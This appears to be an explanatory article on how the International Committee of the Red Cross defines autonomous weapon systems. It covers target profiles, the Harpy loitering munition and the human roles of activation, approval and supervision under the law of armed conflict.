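# How the International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapon systems, and what the person who activates one still decides

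## The ICRC, the law of armed conflict and the wording of the definition

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that uses sensor data to select a target and strikes it without anyone approving that particular strike. The US Navy put one into service in 1980, the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) describes how it searches, tracks and fires with no input from an operator during the engagement. So far militaries have mostly used such weapons against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Sari expects machine learning to extend their use to more kinds of targets and places, and because of that prospect governments have been discussing since 2014 whether to restrict them.

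For most of that time, states had no agreed definition of what they were discussing. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has offered and revised one since 2011. In its best-known version, autonomous weapon systems are those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention, but in the next sentence a person activates or launches the weapon. The ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an explainer for the general public, says this person does not know specifically who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly where and when.

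### The ICRC's standing

The ICRC is a humanitarian organisation based in Geneva. It takes no side in wars and is independent of governments, but it has a mandate from states to protect and assist the victims of armed conflict. They gave it this mandate through the Geneva Conventions of 1949, the treaties that protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in wartime. The ICRC also works to strengthen international humanitarian law, the law that limits how wars are fought, and this work has often concerned weapons. Its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, from March 2024, describes an "effects-based" method, in which the organisation looks at what a weapon does, or foreseeably would do, to civilians and combatants and takes its concerns to governments. The ICRC says it helped in this way to bring about rules on chemical and biological weapons, blinding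 lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

That history gives the ICRC's wording weight when governments discuss a new weapon, and so does lawyers' use of its publications. Sari, for instance, cites the ICRC's study of customary law (the unwritten rules that bind states because they follow them as law) as authority for the duty to verify targets. He also presents the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons alongside those of the US Department of Defense and the chair of the UN talks.

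The ICRC's definition is not binding. States make the law of war through treaties and their own practice, and the ICRC can only recommend. The ICRC (2021) recommended that states adopt new legally binding rules on autonomous weapons, and in the 2024 submission it drafted a definition that a treaty could contain. A government can use a narrower definition without breaking any rule, but the general law of war still applies to all its weapons, whatever it calls them.

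### Distinction, proportionality, precautions and "attack"

The general law does not mention autonomous weapons, and it places its duties on people. The ICRC insists that the users of an autonomous weapon must fulfil the rules on the conduct of hostilities, and that the weapon itself cannot. Three principles matter most here. The fullest account of how they apply to these weapons is in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the ICRC published in October 2025 and reissued in 2026 with a summary.

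The principle of distinction obliges the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. Combatants gain protection when they surrender, or when wounds or sickness leave them defenceless. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets a two-part test for objects. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank will usually pass this test. A civilian vehicle that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers to the front passes only while it is being used that way, an example the ICRC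 uses to show how quickly an object's status can change. This creates a difficulty for anyone who activates a weapon that will strike later, because the target's status may change in between.

Proportionality applies to attacks on targets that have already passed that test. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Commanders have to weigh what they can reasonably foresee when they plan, decide on or launch the attack. The expected civilian harm depends on who is near the target at that hour, and the military advantage of destroying a given vehicle depends on how the wider battle is going.

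Precautions in attack are the practical steps that the law requires before and during an attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I addresses some of them to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These people must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, a duty that lawyers call target verification. They must also choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be protected. Sari points out that the proportionality rule applies only to attacks directed at military objectives, so a commander who has not yet verified the target cannot complete the proportionality assessment.

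Many of these rules apply to "attacks", which Article 49 of the same treaty defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A crew that shoots down an approaching enemy bomber is therefore carrying out an attack in the legal sense, even though it is defending itself. The ICRC reasons that a strike by an autonomous weapon is also an act of violence, so every such strike must comply with the rules on attacks. Article 49 does not specify when an attack begins, or whether ten strikes by a weapon activated once count as one attack or ten. These questions hardly arise with a rifle, but with a weapon that may wait for hours before it fires, the answers determine when the commander must fulfil their duties.

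### The convention and its expert group

The main forum for negotiation has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980 and in force since 1983. Its separate protocols restrict particular weapons, including incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its member states took up autonomous weapons in 2014 and moved the subject in 2016 to a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which is made up of national delegations despite its name. The member states adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019, and the group adopted a set of elements that includes a description of the weapons in September 2026. Decisions require consensus, so one government can hold up a text. The ICRC comments on drafts, and in August 2026 it called the group's draft description "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it (ICRC, 2026).

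### The definition in its 2021 and 2025 wordings

In its most often quoted wording, from May 2021, the ICRC wrote that autonomous weapon systems "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". It explained that once a person has activated or launched the weapon, the weapon "self-initiates or triggers a strike" when information from its sensors fits a generalised "target profile", a set of technical indicators that stands in for the target. The user therefore "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)", or the precise time and place of the strike.

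The October 2025 wording, in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), differs a little. The weapons "select and engage (that is: apply force) to one or more targets", again without human intervention, and again a further sentence brings in the person who activates them. Taken together, the two texts have five parts:

- A weapon system. Sari reports that the law of armed conflict does not define the term, but that military doctrine and scholarship fairly consistently take it to mean a weapon plus the equipment it needs to work, such as sensors, launchers, computers and communications links.
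- It selects. Something in the weapon's sensing and software settles which particular object or person the strike will hit. Sari finds no authoritative account of where this process starts and stops.
- It applies force. Software that only recommends targets to a human staff is outside the definition.
- It does both without human intervention. The strike does not wait for a person to choose or approve it.
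- A person has activated it beforehand.

Both texts mention activation in the explanation but not in the sentence that defines the weapon. The ICRC has never described its subject as a machine that starts wars on its own, though a reader who stops at the defining sentence could easily picture one. The person who activates the weapon has appeared in the wording from an early stage, but not always in the same place.

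### How the wording changed

When the ICRC first raised the subject in 2011, it distinguished "automated" weapons from "autonomous" ones. An automated weapon, once deployed by humans, would independently detect a particular type of target object and fire or detonate. An autonomous weapon would be able to learn or adapt its functioning to changing circumstances, and a "truly autonomous" one would need artificial intelligence capable of implementing international humanitarian law. Under these definitions, a ship's missile-defence gun counted only as automated, and autonomous weapons were largely a future prospect.

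The ICRC later dropped this division between automated and autonomous weapons. In March 2014 it brought officials from 21 states, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, to Geneva to meet 13 independent experts. The background paper for that meeting, which appears in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), explains that both kinds of weapon can independently select and attack targets within the bounds of what humans have programmed, and that the only apparent difference is how much freedom they have in doing so. Automated weapons also raise some of the same legal questions. The paper did not necessarily state the ICRC's official position, but the ICRC (2016) repeated the argument, saying that many experts saw no clear technical line between "highly automated" and "autonomous" weapons and that the core legal and ethical questions were the same for both.

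This is a good argument for a body concerned with effects to make, because a person in the path of a strike is no better off if the software that triggered it was simple. But a definition that ignores sophistication is broad enough to include weapons that armed forces have used for decades and do not regard as a new problem.

Having set aside sophistication as a criterion, the ICRC defined its subject by what the weapon does. For the 2014 meeting, the ICRC (2014) defined autonomous weapon systems as weapons that can "independently select and attack targets", with autonomy in the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking them. These four functions distinguish targeting from tasks such as navigation, which aircraft autopilots have long handled without controversy. The list varied even within the same summary, which elsewhere gives only two critical functions, selecting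 and attacking.

In 2015 the ICRC officially adopted the shorter list, "select" and "attack", and defined the two terms to include the other functions. "Select" covered searching for or detecting, identifying, tracking and selecting a target. "Attack" covered using force against the target, neutralising, damaging or destroying it. The ICRC used "autonomous weapon system" as an umbrella term for weapons in the air, on land and at sea that could do these things without human intervention. It added that after initial activation the weapon system takes on targeting processes that humans ordinarily control directly. The 2015 wording therefore included both activation by a human and the phrase "without human intervention", six years before the text that made this combination familiar.

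Including the earlier steps in "select" made the definition easier to use, since nobody had to ask whether a weapon that tracks but does not acquire should count. But a later reader who sees "select" without the bracket may think it means a single moment of choice, rather than the whole sequence the ICRC meant, which begins with detection.

The ICRC kept using the term "critical functions" for several years. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the report of a second expert meeting in March 2016, refers to weapons "independently selecting and attacking targets without human intervention", where "independently" and "without human intervention" mean the same thing. In August 2017 the ICRC held a round table with independent experts on whether the demand for human control has a moral as well as a legal basis. In the resulting report, *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), it said that humans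 must keep control over weapon systems and the use of force. Its first position paper on military AI, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (June 2019), still described autonomous weapons as those with autonomy in their "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets.

The 2021 text was the largest revision of the definition since 2014. The ICRC dropped "independently" and replaced "attack" with "apply force". Article 49 probably explains the second change. "Attack" is a legal term for something that people plan, decide upon and answer for, so a definition in which weapons attack targets is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's position that only humans can comply with the law. "Apply force" describes the physical event and leaves open who, in law, has attacked. The ICRC's later papers are consistent with this reading. In October 2025 the ICRC objected to describing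 these systems as making a "decision", arguing that a human always decides to launch the weapon and to carry out the attack.

The 2021 definition also introduced the target profile. Earlier versions listed functions that a weapon performs, whereas this one described a causal chain in which sensors take in information, the information matches a stored description, and the match sets off the strike. The ICRC bluntly paraphrased the definition as "weapons that fire themselves when triggered by an object or person" and offered a test: does a person choose the specific target? This test is more useful than the list of functions because an investigator can put it to a crew or a manufacturer without deciding what counts as autonomy.

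Three years later the ICRC tightened the definition because it was drafting for a treaty. Its 2024 submission defines an autonomous weapon system as one whose design lets it select targets and apply force to them "without the need for human intervention after activation". This moved activation into the defining sentence, and the words "without the need for" cover a weapon that could strike unaided even if somebody is watching it. The ICRC added that human inputs that do not materially affect target selection or engagement should not count as intervention. Otherwise a manufacturer could add a button that changes nothing about the choice of target and claim that the weapon was no longer autonomous.

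In its October 2025 paper, the ICRC returned to the shorter core definition and explained its terms. "Without human intervention", it wrote, means that after initial activation by a human, information from the environment triggers the application of force. It listed what the sensors might measure (heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals) and gave examples of a target profile, such as the radar signature or the speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. The phrase is therefore much narrower than it sounds. It refers only to the interval between activation and strike, and to what triggers the strike within that interval. A weapon can meet the definition even though people designed it, wrote its target profile, chose where to use it and switched it on. The paper's definition does not repeat the safeguard about immaterial human inputs, which makes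 it harder to apply to doubtful cases.

The new summary in the 2026 reissue describes weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention", while the body keeps the 2025 sentence. The ICRC describes its changes to the text as editorial, and its explanation of the phrase is unchanged, so the two wordings seem to cover the same weapons. The ICRC also uses the newer wording in a Q&A on military AI. This wording closely resembles the one the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012, which the ICRC quoted in its 2014 summary, but it is unclear whether the ICRC borrowed it.

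"Further" is still the better word because activating the weapon is itself a human intervention, which the shorter sentence seems to rule out until one reads on. But if a person must activate the weapon, in what sense does it then operate without human intervention, and what exactly has that person decided?

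## Selecting and attacking a target

Before an officer activates an autonomous weapon, people decide what kind of target it should strike and where it may search. After activation, the weapon's sensors and software determine which individual object it hits by comparing what they detect with a stored description.

### From target profile to strike

Long before activation, somebody has to describe the target in terms that a sensor can measure. Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy tanks. No sensor measures whether a vehicle belongs to the enemy, so engineers look for physical features that tanks have and most other things lack, such as the heat pattern of the engine. Those features, and the range of readings that count as a match, make up the target profile. *Target profiles* (2019), which Richard Moyes wrote for Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises weapons, defines a profile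 as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. Profiles already in use rely on weight, heat and shape, underwater sound, or the radar signature of an incoming missile.

After activation, the weapon runs through a sequence that Moyes calls "sensor-analysis-force". Its sensors take readings from the surroundings, and software compares them with the target profile, though in the crudest weapons a spring or a tripwire does this. If the readings fall within the profile and any other built-in conditions hold, the weapon applies force to whatever produced them. Otherwise it keeps sensing. No person looks at the readings during this sequence to judge what they came from.

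The ICRC lists four things that have to go right: the profile must fit the legal definition of a military objective, the sensor must measure accurately, the software or fuse must work reliably, and the strike must land on the object that triggered it. A weapon can meet the last three conditions and still destroy the wrong thing because its profile was too broad. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that responds to the heat of any vehicle engine. Its commander intends to attack armoured vehicles, but on a road with civilian traffic the weapon would strike cars just as readily, because they also fit the profile.

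For this reason Moyes calls a profile an approximation of intent. Engineers can narrow the profile, but then the weapon may fail to recognize real targets whose readings differ slightly from it. They have to decide in advance how narrow to make it, for a whole class of objects. Moyes adds that the gap between intent and performance matters more the longer a weapon operates and the more varied the objects it encounters.

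Some participants in the UN talks have suggested a second kind of profile, for things the weapon must spare. The weapon would strike a vehicle with a certain heat pattern, for instance, unless it also detected a medical emblem nearby. Article 36 objects that this reverses the legal presumption that things are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, because the weapon would treat everything that matched its target profile as a target unless it displayed a recognised sign of protection. The objection is strong where designers use exclusions to make up for a target profile that is too broad, but weaker where the profile already identifies military objects reliably and the exclusion is an extra safeguard.

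People are much harder to describe in this way than vehicles. Whether someone may lawfully be attacked can depend on whether they are taking a direct part in the fighting or have surrendered. Maya Brehm, also writing for Article 36, argues that these categories are too fluid for sensors to capture. Detecting a firearm would not be enough to make its holder a valid target, even combined with data about clothing, gestures, height and location.

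### The Harpy

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), carries out the whole sequence of selecting and attacking a target. It is a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) traces the Harpy's origin to the 1982 war in Lebanon, in which Israel used decoy drones and anti-radiation missiles (missiles that home in on radar emissions) against air defences with great success. SIPRI says Israel built on that experience to develop a weapon that could find radars by itself. An air-defence radar can move, but it has to transmit to work, and its transmissions reveal its position.

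Before launch, people assemble a library of radar signals they associate with hostile air defences, and they choose an area to search. A crew then launches the Harpy from a canister on land or on a ship. It flies to the area and circles, for up to nine hours in the Harpy NG version. According to Sari, the weapon searches for any transmitter, compares each signal with the library and commits to attack when it finds a match. Nobody confirms the target. If nothing matches, most loitering munitions destroy themselves, since few models can return to base.

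IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) advertises a weapon that "searches, identifies, acquires, attacks and destroys enemy radar targets". These verbs are close to those the ICRC listed under "select" and "attack" in 2015, so the manufacturer and the ICRC agree about what this weapon does. IAI's website also promotes the Harpy as a weapon that customers can launch without prior intelligence on where the target is, although the ICRC is troubled by users not knowing the target's location.

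Suppose the search area contains two enemy radars, both with signals in the Harpy's library. One crew keeps its radar off all day, while the other transmits for ten minutes in the afternoon. The Harpy strikes the second radar that afternoon, wherever in the area it is. The officer who ordered the launch chose the kind of target and the area, but not which radar would be struck, or exactly where or when. The enemy crew that switched on its radar had more influence on all three than the officer did.

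### What the user does not know

The ICRC's main conclusion from cases like this one is that such weapons fire when "triggered by their environment, not by the user", as its then president, Peter Maurer, said in a speech reported by Defense One (2021). The ICRC's list of things that users are unlikely to know already included the specific target, time and place of a strike, and its current paper adds who and what else the strike will affect, and how. A radar signal, for example, shows the type of transmitter but not whether it stands in a desert or beside a clinic.

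The ICRC is also a little more cautious in the body of the paper than it was in 2021. It writes that users "do not choose, and likely will not know" what will trigger a strike, whereas the earlier text allowed no exceptions. The caution is justified, because an officer with fresh photographs of a single radar in an otherwise empty valley has a very good idea of what the Harpy will hit. One could even say that this officer has chosen the radar, which makes it harder to apply the ICRC's test of whether a person chooses the specific target. Sari accepts that the boundary is gradual, and that a weapon crosses it as its user allows it to attack any member of a class within a search area. The ICRC's 2024 treaty wording gives a firmer answer because it depends on what the weapon's design permits, and the Harpy would strike a second radar instead if one drove into the valley and transmitted first.

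Moyes separates weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from weapons that apply it to a "what". A rifle is in the first group. A soldier sees something, judges what it is and fires at the place where it is at that moment, so the rifle needs no description of the target. A missile sent to fixed coordinates is in the same group, despite its range and electronics. Planners decide that a particular building or radar is at a particular point on the map, and the missile goes to that point. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) notes that a delay between launch and impact does not change this, because the user has still chosen the target, the time and the place. If the radar drives away during the flight, the missile still hits the original point, whereas a Harpy could find the radar at its new position.

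A missile fired at coordinates can also hit the wrong building because of faulty intelligence, or civilians may arrive while it is in the air. The ICRC allows for this when it writes that the legal difficulties of autonomous weapons do not exist "to the same degree" with weapons whose users choose a specific target. But the planners who chose the coordinates had a particular object to investigate before firing, while the officer who launched the Harpy knew only the type of target and the area.

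This difference also explains why SIPRI and the ICRC disagree about whether autonomy makes weapons more precise. SIPRI lists accuracy among the military benefits of autonomy, since a more accurate weapon can carry a smaller warhead and do less damage to its surroundings. The ICRC replied in 2021 that autonomous weapons weaken precision and accuracy because their users know less about the eventual target. SIPRI is describing how close the warhead lands to the object the weapon is aiming at, while the ICRC is concerned with how closely the object it hits matches what a person meant to attack. A Harpy could hit exactly what it aimed at and still hit something its user did not mean to attack.

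In its 2019 report, the ICRC similarly distinguishes reliability from predictability. Reliability concerns how often a system fails, and predictability concerns how it will perform in a particular situation. The report also distinguishes knowing how a system works from knowing what result it will produce. The Harpy's process is easy to describe, and a well-made Harpy may rarely malfunction, but its user cannot say in advance which radar it will destroy, because that depends on what other people do in the search area. The ICRC therefore regards all autonomous weapons, including very simple ones, as unpredictable to some degree.

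### Why only these functions count

Almost every modern weapon does something by itself. Sari mentions navigation, flight control, sensor management, communications, self-diagnosis and the assessment of damage after a strike. The ICRC limits its definition to critical functions, the tasks that determine who or what is attacked. If automating any other function were enough, "autonomous weapon" would cover most of what a modern air force owns. An autopilot doesn't qualify because, although a fault in it can kill people by crashing the aircraft, it doesn't select anyone to attack when it works as intended.

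SIPRI's 2017 study found 154 existing weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. According to the ICRC, 49 of them met its definition of an autonomous weapon system, so about two thirds fell outside it. In another 50, the software recognised targets only to help human operators, who then decided whether to attack.

The ICRC excludes weapons whose autonomy lies solely in navigation or in "locking on" to pre-defined targets. Locking on is the exclusion most likely to confuse newcomers, because a weapon that locks on also senses, compares and strikes. For example, an aircrew may fire an anti-radiation missile at a radar that they have already identified. Like the Harpy, the missile follows radar emissions to their source, but the crew chose that radar, and the missile's sensor only keeps it on course and improves the point of impact. A weapon is therefore autonomous in the ICRC's sense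 only if it uses the matching of signals to determine which individual object it strikes. Engineers use the term more broadly, and SIPRI points out that they often call a missile "autonomous" merely for finding its assigned target unaided.

An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence either. In 2019 the ICRC observed that even a crude, "unintelligent" weapon could have a high degree of autonomy in targeting, and that existing autonomous weapons generally ran on simple rules. The ICRC counts landmines as autonomous weapons, though a landmine may contain no computer. A cruise missile that steers itself across hundreds of kilometres to a fixed point is far more advanced but does not meet the definition.

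In machine learning, software derives its own rules from examples. The resulting target profile may depend on image features that no human would notice or think important, so users may struggle to predict what else will match it. If the software goes on learning after activation, the profile may no longer be the one the commander considered. The ICRC thinks such weapons would probably be unlawful, because their users could not direct them at a specific military objective. This judgement concerns the danger of particular weapons, which would count as autonomous whether or not they learned.

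The definition concerns functions, so autonomous weapons are not a physically distinct class of machine. Many remote-controlled weapons already find and track targets, but a person has to fire them. The ICRC warned in 2021 that a software upgrade, or "even just a change of doctrine", could let such weapons fire without that person.

### Sari's account of selection

The discussion so far assumes that the meaning of "select" is clear, but Sari argues that armed forces do not select targets in the way the ICRC's definition suggests. The definition says that weapons select targets without human intervention, which suggests that selection takes place after activation and that the machine does all of it. Sari notes that to select ordinarily means to choose between alternatives according to some criteria, and that military doctrine spreads this choice over many steps.

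His main example is the procedure NATO prescribes for planned strikes. NATO's governing council approves the broad sets of targets that planners may consider. Intelligence staff look for candidates, identify each one, work out what it contributes to the enemy's operations, and submit it to a list. Other staff check whether the intelligence is accurate and up to date. Each candidate then goes through a formal review of whether it is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement permit an attack. Planners rank those that pass, and the commander approves a final list. Before firing, the unit carrying out the strike must still confirm that the object is the approved target. Every stage removes some candidates. When a target turns up too late for the full procedure, staff apply the same kinds of criteria in a shorter, less formal sequence.

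A Harpy performs only the last steps of this process. Before launch, people decide that air-defence radars are military objectives worth attacking, which signals identify them and where to search. The weapon then finds a transmitter, checks its signal and attacks. Sari concludes that target selection is never fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon. It would be fully automated only if "target selection" meant the machine's part alone.

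He then sets out three ways in which people and machines might divide the work:

- **The weapon runs the whole process.** It would discover candidates, investigate them, check the intelligence, assess their legality and confirm their identity before striking. Sari considers this unrealistic at present. A deployed weapon would need computing power close to that of an intelligence headquarters, live access to its data and the ability to judge how far to trust a source. He discusses the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a loitering munition that UN experts reported in use in Libya in 2020, and finds that even their account does not show it doing all this.
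- **People select a single target and the weapon only attacks it.** Missiles sent to fixed coordinates belong here, as do missiles that home in on one chosen radar. The weapon selects nothing, however cleverly it steers.
- **People choose a category and the weapon finds the instances.** The Harpy is Sari's example. He expects most autonomous weapons to work like this, performing the few selection tasks that are needed to find and strike individual members of the category.

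Sari's argument makes the ICRC's wording more exact without refuting it. The ICRC limits "without human intervention" to what happens after activation, and people write the target profile before then. Sari favours the short formula "select and engage", reading "select" broadly to include identifying the target. Governments have disagreed about whether it does. He wants attention to shift to which selection tasks people perform before activation and which they leave to the weapon. His account does correct the ICRC's 2019 description, in which the weapon "takes on the targeting functions that would normally be carried out by humans", because the weapon takes on only some of those functions, near the end of the targeting process.

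The correction matters in practice because a government could use the broad sense of "select" to argue that a weapon is autonomous only if it carries out the whole selection process without human help. On Sari's evidence, nobody has deployed such a weapon, so the definition would cover nothing now in use. The United Kingdom came near to this position in 2018. It maintained that systems like the Phalanx naval gun can detect a target from parameters that a person has set, but cannot both detect and select one by their own reasoning. Sari's reading avoids this problem, since it allows a weapon to be autonomous even when people do much of the selecting. More exact wording would describe weapons that, once activated, find and strike individual members of a category that people have chosen.

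### Whether a matching machine chooses anything

A more radical objection is that the Harpy selects nothing, because it only compares signals and finds one that fits. Moyes's account gives this some support. In his description, a weapon attacks the source of a pattern in its sensor data, rather than things as people understand them, and does not distinguish an intended target from anything else that produces the same pattern. The ICRC also refuses to say that these weapons make a "decision". Sari uses a related argument to exclude mines, which in his view merely react and do not compare alternatives, although the ICRC includes them.

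The Harpy does not weigh reasons for and against an attack, as the objection says, but it does select a target in a weaker sense of the word. A sieve selects grains of sand by size, though the person who made it did not pick out the individual grains. If two radars are transmitting at once and both match, the Harpy's software has to determine which one to attack, using a rule that engineers wrote without knowing about either radar. That is enough for the ICRC's test, which depends on whether a person chose the specific target, not on what goes on inside the machine.

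The objection that software does not choose its target also fails to show that the Harpy is an ordinary weapon, because if the officer did not choose the radar either, nobody did. A defender of the weapon could answer that the officer chose every matching radar in the area together, as a gunner who shells a wood accepts responsibility for hitting whoever is in it. This answer is reasonable when the area is small, the search is short and the officer has recent information about everything there that might match. It is weaker after the Harpy has circled for eight hours, because radars that nobody had seen at launch may have moved into the area.

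## Activation, approval and supervision: where people remain involved

The officer who launches a Harpy and the people who assembled its library of radar signals all take part in the attack. "Without human intervention" therefore means only that nobody has to choose or approve the particular strike after activation.

### What "without human intervention" means

In October 2025, the ICRC gave the phrase "without human intervention" a special meaning that depends only on what triggers the strike. A strike can therefore count as being without human intervention even if the control room is full of people and hundreds more worked on the weapon beforehand. The ICRC had already read the phrase this way in *Autonomous weapons* (2021), a statement to the UN talks, which said that the weapons act without human intervention "in the sense that they are triggered by their environment".

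Someone who reads the defining sentence without the stipulation could argue that any weapon a person has switched on has had human intervention, and that no weapon is therefore autonomous. The word "further" in the ICRC's 2026 summary rules out this argument because it implies that activation was already an intervention. It also implies that a human activated the weapon, which "once activated" alone does not specify.

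The ICRC uses "activation" to mean the moment from which a weapon "no longer requires human intervention" to select and engage targets, which can come after it is switched on. A ship's gun can have power and a working radar while its crew still decides when to fire. The crew activates the gun by switching it to automatic mode. If they return it to manual control and later switch it back, they activate it again. Operators activate a Harpy by launching it.

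Taken literally, the ICRC's explanations are circular. It explains "without human intervention" by what happens after activation, and activation as the point after which the weapon needs no human intervention. One can avoid this circularity by using the ICRC's account of the trigger to describe activation as the human act after which a match between sensor readings and target profile is enough to cause a strike. This wording is not the ICRC's, but it fits the ICRC's examples and helps with doubtful cases because it does not require identifying a particular switch.

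Someone has to choose which autonomous weapon to use, where, when and for what mission. These choices matter more than the act of activating the weapon, which puts them into effect.

### Four points at which people take part

People can be involved at four points in the use of a weapon, but involvement at only one of them excludes the weapon from the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon system.

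| Point of involvement | What people do | Does it take the weapon out of the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Write the target profile, program the software, test the weapon | No |
| Activation | Choose the weapon, place, time and mission, then switch it on or launch it | No |
| Approval | Decide to strike one particular target | Yes, if the weapon cannot strike without this decision |
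| Supervision | Watch the activated weapon, with the power to stop it | No |

A weapon can count as autonomous even if people have prepared it very thoroughly. To make this clear, the Group of Governmental Experts (2025) included a sentence in its December draft, the *Rolling text*, saying that a weapon still counts if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. At the group's September session, some delegations wanted to add "identify" to the functions that an autonomous weapon performs. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025), an account of that session, reports that some took "identify" to mean recognising an object that matches a profile, while others took it to mean developing the profile. The ICRC warned that under the second reading a weapon might have to develop its own target profile to count as autonomous, which many existing autonomous weapons cannot do.

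Approval often happens at the same moment as activation. An aircrew that fires a missile at a radar it has already identified chooses the target and launches the weapon in one act. Any assessment of human involvement therefore has to consider what the person who launched the weapon had chosen, as well as whether anybody acts after launch.

Approval and supervision are easy to confuse because in both cases an operator sits at a screen and can prevent a strike. A simple test, though not one the ICRC proposes, is to ask what happens if the operator falls asleep. A weapon that needs approval will not fire, but one that is only supervised will still strike. Suppose a weapon displays a target, counts down ten seconds and fires unless somebody objects. By this test, the operator is supervising and the weapon is autonomous, even if its manufacturer calls this human approval.

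### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers, engineers and campaigners often describe the same arrangements in terms of a loop. In its 2019 report, the ICRC explains the loop as a cycle in which a machine senses its surroundings, processes that information and acts. A human is "in the loop" if the machine cannot act until that person approves, and "on the loop" if the person watches and can step in. "Out of the loop" means that nobody has either role.

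The "loop" vocabulary has no term for activation or preparation. An officer who decides to use a Harpy, picks the search area and orders the launch, but does not supervise the weapon afterward, counts as "out of the loop", although the attack would not have happened without that officer. Much like "without human intervention", the phrase misleadingly suggests that nobody was involved, when it only describes the period after launch.

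The ICRC's 2019 report also says a system may contain several loops, with one controlling specific functions and a higher-level one setting general goals. The officer at lunch is outside the loop that finds and strikes the radar but was part of the planning loop that morning. A government that promises to keep a human in the loop could therefore mean that a person will approve every strike, or only that a person will issue the order for the mission. The two promises can be told apart by asking, as the ICRC does, whether a person chooses the specific target.

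### Supervised weapons and slow supervisors

The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. This is hard to reconcile with a definition in which the weapons act without human intervention after activation, since it is unclear why a weapon counts as autonomous if its operator can intervene at any moment.

A supervised weapon is best understood as autonomous because being able to intervene is different from intervening. When a supervised gun shoots down a missile and the operator does nothing, the strike was triggered by a match between sensor data and the gun's target profile. If the operator stops the gun, a person has intervened, but no strike takes place. The gun is autonomous in both cases because it would have fired without the operator's help. The ICRC came closest to stating this distinction in 2024, with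 the phrase "without the need for human intervention". The word "can" in the 2026 summary has a similar effect, since a weapon that can strike without further intervention may still have a supervisor. The core sentence of the 2025 paper contains neither wording, so readers have to infer the distinction from the explanation that follows.

In 2021 the ICRC listed what these supervisors can do as "authorize, override, veto or deactivate". The last three are forms of supervision, but a weapon that has to wait for authorisation is not autonomous by the ICRC's own test. According to the 2019 report, the operator can also verify a target before the attack in many cases. Presumably these operators can approve a strike but the weapon does not need their approval, or their weapons have several modes, only some of which are autonomous. If so, "almost all" covers very different arrangements, from a crew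 that checks each target to one that watches a screen in case something goes wrong.

Even an attentive supervisor may be unable to stop the weapon. According to the ICRC, a supervisor needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a working link or physical control. Time is often the scarcest of these. Air-defence systems with human supervisors have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate the system. Taking back control can also be dangerous. The ICRC gives the example of an airline pilot who switches off the autopilot without understanding the current state of the flight, which could be catastrophic. A supervisor who switches off a missile-defence gun because of a doubtful radar track faces a comparable problem, since the next track may be a real missile.

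Supervision does not take an autonomous weapon out of the ICRC's definition, however quickly the operator can intervene. But the operator's speed can make a large difference to whether using the weapon is lawful. The ICRC argues that if a weapon strikes too fast for people to intervene, and another feasible weapon would let them intervene and reduce civilian harm, the duty to take precautions may require the commander to use the other weapon. In *Operationalising human control*, an article for the military website Grounded Curiosity, ICRC legal adviser Emily Defina goes further and suggests that armed forces may need to design and use autonomous systems at human speed. This would give supervisors time to intervene, but a gun that has only seconds to stop a missile would lose much of its advantage.

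Governments disagree about whether supervision has to be continuous. At the UN talks in September 2026, Turkey stated for the record that the agreed text's references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of use, according to a United Nations transcript. The ICRC wants supervision and the ability to deactivate the weapon "to the maximum extent feasible", and where people cannot intervene, it wants the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself.

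### Approval within seconds

If software recommends targets to an operator and a connected gun cannot fire until the operator presses a button, the gun is not autonomous under the ordinary wording of the definition, because it needs approval. But if the operator always presses the button within two seconds, the gun may carry out exactly the same strikes as it would without approval, at most two seconds later.

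The ICRC describes two tendencies that could produce such an operator. One is automation bias, or trusting a machine too much. The other is the "moral buffer", or shifting responsibility onto the machine as if it were a legitimate authority. The ICRC raises both as problems for supervision, but they are just as much a problem for approval, because an operator who trusts the software completely has little reason to study its recommendations.

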